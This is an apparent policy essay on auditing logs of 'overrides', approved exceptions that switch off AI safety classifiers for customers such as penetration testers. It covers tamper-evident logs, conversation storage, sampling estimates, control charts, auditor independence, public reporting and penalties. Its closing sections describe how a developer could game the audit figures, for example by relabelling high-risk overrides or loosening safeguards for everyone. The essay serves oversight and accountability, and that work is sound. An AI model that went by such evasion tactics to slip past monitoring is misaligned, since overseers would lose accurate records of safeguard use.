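Merkle trees already protect a much larger system, Certificate Transparency, which records website certificates in public logs. A browser trusts a bank's website because a certification authority has signed a certificate for the bank's name, but a careless or hacked authority may give someone else a certificate for the same name. Each log returns a signed receipt for a certificate, browsers can reject certificates without one, and the bank can search the logs for certificates it never ordered.

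Browsers reject unlogged certificates, which gives certificate authorities a strong reason to log everything. AI overrides have no equivalent, because a tester who gets a working exploit has no reason to reject it for lack of a log receipt. Ashdown's administrators could, however, search the log as the bank does, by reading the entries under their own grant number. Overrides that none of their testers made would suggest a stolen password.

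Laurie and colleagues also warn that a dishonest log operator can show different people different versions of the log. A developer might give a regulator one root and its customers another. The recipients can detect this by comparing roots, so the developer should send the same root to several organizations that have no reason to cover for it.

Overrides usually involve secrets, which makes court orders a closer comparison than certificates. American judges order technology companies to hand over users' data and seal many of the orders so that suspects don't find out. Seals are supposed to be temporary, but courts often forget to lift them. Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, designed a public log for such orders:

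1. The judge posts a commitment to the order, along with the date when the seal expires.
2. The police or other agency posts a commitment to its request, with a mathematical proof that the request matches an order. This "zero-knowledge" proof reveals nothing else about either document.
3. The company does the same for the data it hands over.
4. When the seal expires, the judge opens the commitment, and anyone can check that the order is the original one.

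A commitment lets a judge fix the contents of an order without revealing them. A simple version is c = H(order ‖ r), where H is a cryptographic hash function and r is a long random number. Without r, outsiders can't test guesses about the contents. Once the judge reveals the order and r, anyone can recalculate c to check that the order hasn't changed.

An AI developer could post a commitment for every grant, with its access tier and end date. The public could then count grants and see which had expired, without learning that a particular bank is testing its defenses. If the date of a single grant would reveal too much, the developer could post the commitments in weekly batches.

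Frankle and colleagues' design assumes that courts will follow the procedure, though agencies and companies may be dishonest. They mention a Brooklyn prosecutor, arrested in 2016, who had forged judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest. The assumption about courts doesn't carry over to AI, because the developer both grants the exception and runs the system that uses it, so there is no trusted judge. Frankle and colleagues also concede that technology alone can't force the log to match real events. An agency and a company may expose each other's omissions, but if they collude they can post nothing. A developer and a paying customer could both prefer to have no record, so the cloud companies' usage figures may be more useful than any of the cryptography.

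The same design includes a way to add up secret numbers. Suppose a developer has issued 120 grants and doesn't want competitors to know. It splits 120 into three random-looking numbers, such as 700, −900 and 320, and sends one to each of three trustees. Other developers do the same. Each trustee adds up the numbers it received, and the three subtotals add up to the industry's total, without any trustee learning a company's figure. In tests with twelve trustees, Frankle and colleagues calculated a total for 1,000 judges in under 20 seconds, so computing time is no obstacle. But an industry total would hide a single developer that approves everybody, so this method is a fallback for companies that refuse to publish their own numbers.

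### Who keeps the conversations

A complete log is worth stealing. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that it may contain whole tasks, the model's reasoning and personal data. Ashdown's conversations would include working attacks on clients that haven't fixed their systems yet. The log entries should therefore be stored separately from the conversations, and developers have several options for the conversations:

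| Design | Can reviewers judge how well? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the log entries | Barely: dates, categories and scope | Nobody can read what the customer asked |
| The customer keeps the conversations | Yes, if the customer still has them | The customer under review controls the evidence |
| Delete soon, but save a random sample | Yes, for the sample | Rare misuse may not be in it |
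| Seal the conversations and open them for cause | Yes, for the ones someone opens | Misuse that nobody suspects stays sealed |

All four can answer "how often", so privacy is not a good reason to have no log.

Keeping only the log entries is safest for customers, but a burst of overrides under one job number still shows that a test is under way. Hashes can also reveal prompts, because someone with a list of likely prompts can hash each one and look for a match. Adding a secret random number to each prompt before hashing prevents this.

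The hash in the log is more useful when customers store the conversations themselves. Under Anthropic's planned Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, customers pay for that storage and can also hold the encryption keys. The Stack reports that they set their own retention policies. If the developer's log holds a hash of each conversation, the auditor can tell if a customer has edited it. The customer can still delete conversations, so the grant should require it to keep them until the audit is over. The auditor should count a missing conversation as an unsupported override, since otherwise a customer could improve its results by deleting the worst cases.

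Customers who won't accept long storage could agree to let the developer keep a small sample. The developer would delete most conversations on the usual schedule, but first set aside perhaps one override in 200 at random, plus every override in the most dangerous categories. It can encrypt each saved conversation with a separate key and destroy that key after the review. This makes the text unreadable but leaves its hash in the tree, so the other proofs still work.

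Sealed storage suits the most sensitive work, such as tests of power grids. The developer encrypts each conversation and splits the key among itself, the customer and an outside auditor, so that none of them can open it alone. The grant should list the grounds for opening a conversation, such as an attack that resembles the customer's work or a complaint from a system's owner. It should also allow some conversations to be opened at random, because an auditor can't tell from those opened on suspicion how many of the other overrides were justified.

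## Auditing an override log: a worked example, the reviewers and the public report

With a complete log and enough stored conversations, an auditor can estimate how many overrides went beyond what their grants allowed. The audit below uses an invented developer and invented figures. It covers one quarter, in which the developer had 5,000 approved customers, each holding one grant.

The log contains 2,000,000 overrides. The silent classifier put 20,000 of them in high-risk categories, such as attacks on industrial control systems. The developer first sends the auditor the log's root, a code that locks in its contents. The auditor then draws one random sample from the high-risk overrides and another from the rest. This order prevents anyone from altering entries after learning which ones the reviewers will read.

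### One quarter's overrides

| | High-risk | Ordinary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 20,000 | 1,980,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Reviewed | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Outside the grant's scope | 30 (5%) | 2 (0.5%) | 32 |
| Estimated number outside scope | 1,000 | 9,900 | 10,900 |
| 95% interval | 700 to 1,400 | 2,700 to 35,700 | 3,700 to 36,700 |

About 0.5% of all overrides were outside scope, but the interval for the total is very wide, and nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the ordinary group. The standard errors of the two estimates are:

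- high-risk: 20,000 × √(0.05 × 0.95/600) ≈ 180
- ordinary: 1,980,000 × √(0.005 × 0.995/400) ≈ 7,000

Each bad case in the high-risk sample stands for 33 overrides, and each one in the ordinary sample stands for 4,950. If the reviewers decided that one of the bad cases in the ordinary sample was not bad after all, the estimated total would fall from 10,900 to 5,950.

An auditor with 1,000 reviews can estimate the total most precisely by dividing them in proportion to each group's size times √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which gives about 970 ordinary cases and 30 high-risk ones. This would cut the standard error by about a third, but the auditor would learn very little from 30 cases about the overrides that can do the most damage.

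It seems better to keep the 600 high-risk reviews and raise the ordinary ones from 400 to 2,400, which cuts the standard error to about 2,900. At 15 minutes a case, the quarter's reviews would take 750 hours instead of 250, or about one and a half full-time reviewers. Software can reduce the work by checking every override against the dates, users and categories in its grant, so that reviewers read the sampled cases only for questions that can't be settled from the log.

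When reviewers find a bad case, they should read more from the same customer, but leave these extra cases out of the estimate.

### Are the grants getting worse?

The auditor also opens 250 randomly chosen grant files each quarter and counts those in which the evidence doesn't support the stated grounds. The usual share is 4%. A control chart, a tool from factory quality control, plots the share each quarter and shows how far chance alone is likely to move it:

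upper control limit = 0.04 + 3 × √(0.04 × 0.96/250) ≈ 0.077, or 7.7%

This quarter, 20 grants (8%) were unsupported, which is a signal because the limit allows at most 19 (7.6%). If nothing had changed, quarterly audits would find 20 or more by chance about once in 90 years.

The chart is much worse at catching small changes. If the true share rose to 6%, each quarter would have only about a 12% chance of giving a signal, so the average wait would be around two years. Combining the last four quarters gives 1,000 files and lowers the limit to 5.9%, so a lasting rise to 6% has a better than even chance of showing after a full year.

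The 4% should come from a fixed baseline period. If the auditor recalculates it every year from recent results, the limit will rise along with the drift, much as shuttle engineers came to judge new damage against the damage they had already accepted.

A signal could also mean that the reviewers have become stricter. To test this, they can regrade some files from an earlier quarter without knowing the date or the original grade.

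### Why the same chart fails on millions of requests

The same chart would work poorly for the override rate, even though the log already has the numbers for it, because the limits would be too narrow. Suppose the 2,000,000 overrides came from 10,000,000 occasions on which the safeguard would have applied, a rate of 20%. The formula gives limits of 19.96% and 20.04%. One large customer starting a project could push the rate outside them, so there would be an alarm almost every quarter and people would soon ignore it.

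*Prime Charts for Count Data with Very Large Subgroups* shows the problem with 20 weeks of data from Britain's National Health Service emergency departments, which had about 280,000 visits a week. Staff saw 95.3% of patients within four hours. The ordinary limits are about 95.2% and 95.4%. Of the 20 weeks, 16 fall outside them, although the chapter finds no sign of more than the usual week-to-week variation.

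The formula assumes that the underlying rate is constant and that results vary only by chance. Laney writes in *P-Charts and U-Charts Work (But Only Sometimes)* that engineers at Western Electric already knew in the 1950s that this assumption could fail. In a sample of 250 files, chance variation can hide small real changes in the rate. That variation almost disappears with millions of requests, so every real change shows, including those that don't matter.

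Laney's correction measures how much the rate normally moves:

1. For each week, divide the distance from the average by that week's standard error.
2. Take the average change in this number from one week to the next, and divide it by 1.128.
3. Multiply the width of the ordinary limits by the result.

For the hospital data the multiplier is about 10.6, which widens the limits to roughly 94.0% and 96.6%, and all 20 weeks fall inside them. A developer would need a reasonably long history to do this, so weekly override rates are more useful than quarterly ones.

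### Who uses the exceptions and who approves them

The total number of overrides can stay the same while the mix of customers using them changes. In the example, one customer makes 30% of the overrides, nine others make 5% each, and the remaining 4,990 share 25%. The Herfindahl index, a common measure of concentration, is the sum of the squared shares. Here it is 0.30² + 9 × 0.05², or 0.1125, leaving out the small customers, who add almost nothing. Dividing 1 by the index gives about nine, so use is as concentrated as if nine customers made equal shares of all the overrides. If the largest customer's share grew to 50% and the next nine fell to 3% each, the result would drop to about four, even with the same total.

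The auditor should read the largest customer's grant file in every audit, because a mistake in that grant could affect 600,000 overrides a quarter. Heavy use isn't evidence of misuse, as the Boston prescribers showed.

Checking whether a few approvers signed most of the unsupported grants can help explain a bad result. Say ten approvers each signed 25 of the 250 grants in the sample. If one of them signed nine of the 20 unsupported grants, instead of the two an even spread would give, the auditor should start with that person's other decisions. If all ten signed about two each, the cause is more likely to be loose guidance or a change in who applies. The comparison is only fair if the developer assigns applications at random, since one approver may otherwise get all the difficult ones.

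Screening many people or customers produces false alarms. *Detecting and Visualizing Outliers in Provider Profiling Using Funnel Plots* notes that analysts often set limits that 5% or 0.2% of normal performers will cross by chance. With 5,000 customers, that means 250 or 10 false alarms. Ordinary differences between institutions add more. In *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance*, several of 41 hospitals looked unusual before the analysts allowed for such differences. Afterward only two did, and one of those had done better than expected. An outlier is therefore a reason to read the files, and no one should lose access because of a chart alone.

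The auditor should also compare the purposes that customers give:

| Stated purpose | Baseline year | This quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Testing own systems | 60% | 40% |
| Testing clients' systems | 25% | 35% |
| Research | 10% | 10% |
| Other | 5% | 15% |

Adding up the changes without their signs and halving the sum gives 20 percentage points, so one grant in five would have to change purpose to restore the old mix. The auditor has to compare against the baseline year, because a shift of two or three points each quarter would always look small. The auditor should also examine the growth of "other", since wiretap reports show how much such a category can hide. The auditor can also compare stated purposes with the log. A customer whose grant covers its own systems shouldn't have a log full of jobs for clients.

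### How much access an audit needs

How far anyone can trust these figures depends on what the auditor was allowed to see. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of whole companies. The last column applies them to overrides:

| Level | Length and rough cost | Typical access | What it could show about overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
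| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–$600,000 | The model with classifiers on and off, a few internal documents | Whether a procedure exists and the safeguards behave as described |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Samples of logs, decision records, staff interviews | Whether sampled grants and overrides met the standard |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | All systems, relevant internal messages, continuous monitoring | Whether major exceptions are justified as they happen, and most hidden ones |
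| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records down to the hardware, surprise inspections, several independent teams | Whether the company secretly runs models without safeguards |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be feasible by early 2027 if investment began soon, and AAL-4 by late 2027.

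The worked audit roughly corresponds to AAL-2. At that level, auditors assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them and that the areas they sample are representative. The audit could therefore find careless approvals but would probably miss a separate system the company had kept out of the log.

AAL-3 includes reviewing "safety exceptions" as they happen. This may be practical earlier than the rest of the level, because the auditor needs a live copy of the grant log and its supporting files but doesn't need access to the models' internals.

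### Internal staff, outside auditors and government

| Reviewer | Access needed | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal staff | Live log, conversations, settings files, power to suspend a grant | Can act the same day | Their managers also want to keep customers |
| Paid outside auditor | Full copy of the log, grant files, staff, cloud billing counts, a secure room for reading conversations | Can give outsiders a verdict | Wants the client's next contract |
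| Government body | Legal power to get records from developers, customers and cloud companies, and security clearances | Can compare records that a developer doesn't control | May itself be a customer or an approver |

Developers prefer to give their own staff the main role. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes risk assessment as the work of internal teams, which outsiders can complement "where appropriate". Internal reviewers know the systems best, and only they can stop a bad override within minutes. But Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit too dependent on the company to reassure outsiders, and the Justice Department's lenient reviews of its own wiretap applications support this view.

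A government body would be the best auditor for classified work and for cases where a developer and a customer both want to hide something. However, the US government helps decide who gets Anthropic's Specialized Access, and an agency shouldn't audit its own approvals. An inspector general outside the approving office could audit those approvals.

Outside auditors are about to get more of this work. The six companies in the White House accord have promised to hire them, and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance by the end of January. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges set no date for finishing the audits. The accord also doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor or what independence requires, according to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*. Desai runs a firm that sells such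 audits and would benefit from stricter entry rules, but the accord does leave both terms undefined.

### Who pays the auditor

The best evidence on payment comes from a field experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator on 473 industrial plants. Under the usual system, plants chose and paid their own auditors. For a random half of the plants, the experiment changed four things:

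- The regulator's scheme assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of measuring.
- Independent technicians repeated a random 20% of the readings, unannounced.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on their accuracy.

Under the usual system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often just below it. The changes cut these false reports by about 80%. The same auditors were more honest at plants in the new scheme than at their other clients, so the result doesn't just reflect better auditors. Plants in the scheme also polluted less.

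The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. A pollution reading is also easier to repeat than a judgment about a customer's paperwork. Still, a second auditor could regrade a random fifth of the grant files, and low agreement would mean that either an auditor was careless or the standard was vague.

Experience with the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires large online platforms to hire and pay auditors each year, is less encouraging. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reports that three big accounting firms did 17 of the first 19 audits. The social network X used a different firm, FTI Consulting, and was the only company to receive negative opinions on its duties to assess and reduce risks to society. X rejected the recommendations and hired a new auditor, which gave no conclusion on the duties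 that the European Commission was investigating. Changing auditors straight after an unfavorable report looks bad, although a change can be healthy and some other EU rules require it.

The platforms also influenced the standard. In *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, Holznagel (2025) found that Facebook's auditor had agreed not to give opinions on what the law means and relied on Facebook's own definitions, such as 72 hours for "timely". An override auditor who accepts the developer's definition of "authorized testing" could pass almost anything. But paid auditors do find faults. The trade magazine Compact reports that every 2024 audit except Wikipedia's included some negative conclusions.

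Rules for financial and similar audits often treat a client as a threat to the auditor's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the auditor's fees. Brundage and colleagues warn that such limits may be hard to meet with so few frontier developers. They list payment by insurers, by regulators or through an industry levy as alternatives, without choosing one. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that developers pay into a common fund started by the Frontier Model Forum. Such a fund would help only if someone other than the developers controlled it and assigned the auditors. The six companies in the accord could set this up by contract, without a new law.

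### A one-page public report

Here is what the invented developer's report might contain:

| Item | This quarter |
|---|---|
| Auditor | Named firm, assigned at random, paid from a common pool |
| Assurance level | AAL-2; classified work not covered |
| Applications | 900 received: 610 granted, 190 refused, 100 withdrawn or pending |
| Grants in force | 5,000, including 350 with no review in the past year |
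| Overrides | 2,000,000 on 10,000,000 occasions (20%) |
| Exempt requests missing from the log | 4,100 found, 3,900 of them traced to crashes |
| High-risk overrides outside scope | About 1,000 (700 to 1,400) |
| Ordinary overrides outside scope | About 9,900 (2,700 to 35,700) |
| Most serious cases | 4 in the sample; owners of the affected systems informed |
| Conversations missing from the sample | 3, all counted as outside scope |
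| Unsupported grants | 20 of 250 (8%), above the 7.7% limit |
| Refused applications that met the standard | 9 of 100 reviewed |
| Largest customer | 30% of overrides |
| Changes to rules or classifiers | Dated list, with counts under the old and new versions |
| Required corrections | List with deadlines and progress since the last report |

The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* argues that evaluators should publish as much as possible by default. The UK AI Security Institute, describing that paper, notes an exception for material such as datasets on weapons or hacking and details of jailbreaks. An override audit should keep customers' names, their conversations, unfixed flaws and the kinds of request the classifier tends to miss confidential. Exact counts can identify a customer when a tier has only a few members, so the developer could merge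 such tiers in the public table.

The sampling rate can be public. In Gujarat, auditors knew that technicians would repeat one reading in five, but not which ones.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that boards, and in some cases regulators, receive the full report, while the public gets a summary that the auditor confirms is fair. The summary should also state how much the developer removed and why, so that readers can tell whether the developer left out a customer's name or a bad result.

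### How a developer could improve the figures without improving anything

Once people have to meet a target, they tend to improve the number instead of the thing it measures, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Several of the figures above are vulnerable to this problem.

**Splitting and merging grants.** An 8% failure rate would mean about 400 unsupported grants among the 5,000. If the developer divides 1,600 well-documented grants into four each, it has 9,800 grants and the rate falls to 4.1%. It could instead merge the 400 unsupported grants into 40 broad ones, which would lower the rate to 0.9%. The auditor should therefore count customers as well as grants, and report what share of overrides came from unsupported grants, because splitting or merging grants changes neither figure.

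If the developer relabels half of the high-risk overrides as ordinary, the estimate for high-risk overrides outside scope falls from 1,000 to 500. The other 500 are now among 1,990,000 ordinary overrides, where a sample of 400 would include only 0.1 of them on average. To catch this, the auditor needs to run the old classifier on the new traffic and sample the cases whose label changed.

**Loosening the safeguard for everyone.** If nobody needs permission to write exploits, out-of-scope exploits no longer appear in the log. The same happened to vulnerability searches when Anthropic opened them to all users of Fable 5.1. After such a change, the developer should keep publishing for at least a year how many requests of that kind its models answer, with or without a grant. Readers could then see whether the total amount of risky work had fallen or only the amount done under a grant.

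**Discouraging legitimate use.** A developer can get excellent figures by making the application process so slow that only large firms bother. The FBI's experience suggests that careful people may also give up on justified uses. Reviewers should grade refused applications by the same standard as approved ones. In the example, 9 of the 100 refusals sampled were wrong, so about 17 of the quarter's 190 refused applications probably deserved approval. The auditor could also ask applicants why they withdrew, because the log doesn't record their reasons.

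Quarterly results that look suspiciously good are another warning sign. The false pollution readings in Gujarat clustered just below the legal limit. If a developer reports 18 or 19 unsupported grants out of 250 quarter after quarter, the auditor should have someone else regrade the files.

### After a bad result

Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven US security regimes in industries such as nuclear power and health care. The enforcement tools they propose for AI include correction plans, penalties that increase with repeated failures, suspension and public disclosure. For the invented developer, the response could go like this:

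1. On the day reviewers confirm a serious case, the developer suspends the grant and warns the owner of any system that the customer attacked.
2. Within two weeks, a second reviewer regrades the 20 unsupported grants. The developer may correct factual errors, and the auditor records every grade that changes.
3. Within a month, the developer rechecks other grants from the same approvers or the same period. Customers whose grants lack support must supply evidence or return to the default safeguards.
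4. The next quarter's sample grows from 250 grants to 500, which lowers the control limit to 6.6%.
5. After another signal, the developer stops making new grants of that kind until a later audit is back within the limit.

In a voluntary scheme, nothing forces a developer to take any of these steps. The board committees planned under the accord could adopt them before anyone knows whose grants will fail. Customers could also require them in their contracts.

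If an honest mistake carries the same penalty as a hidden one, approvers will stop reporting mistakes and may refuse good applications to be safe. The heaviest penalties should be for unlogged overrides, false entries and deleted conversations, because these prevent anyone from finding the other problems.

If most of the estimated 9,900 ordinary overrides outside scope were harmless tests run a day or two after the client's deadline, suspending thousands of testers would achieve very little. The developer should instead change the rule to allow a short extension when the client agrees, record the date of the change, and let reviewers spend their time on the 1,000 high-risk cases.
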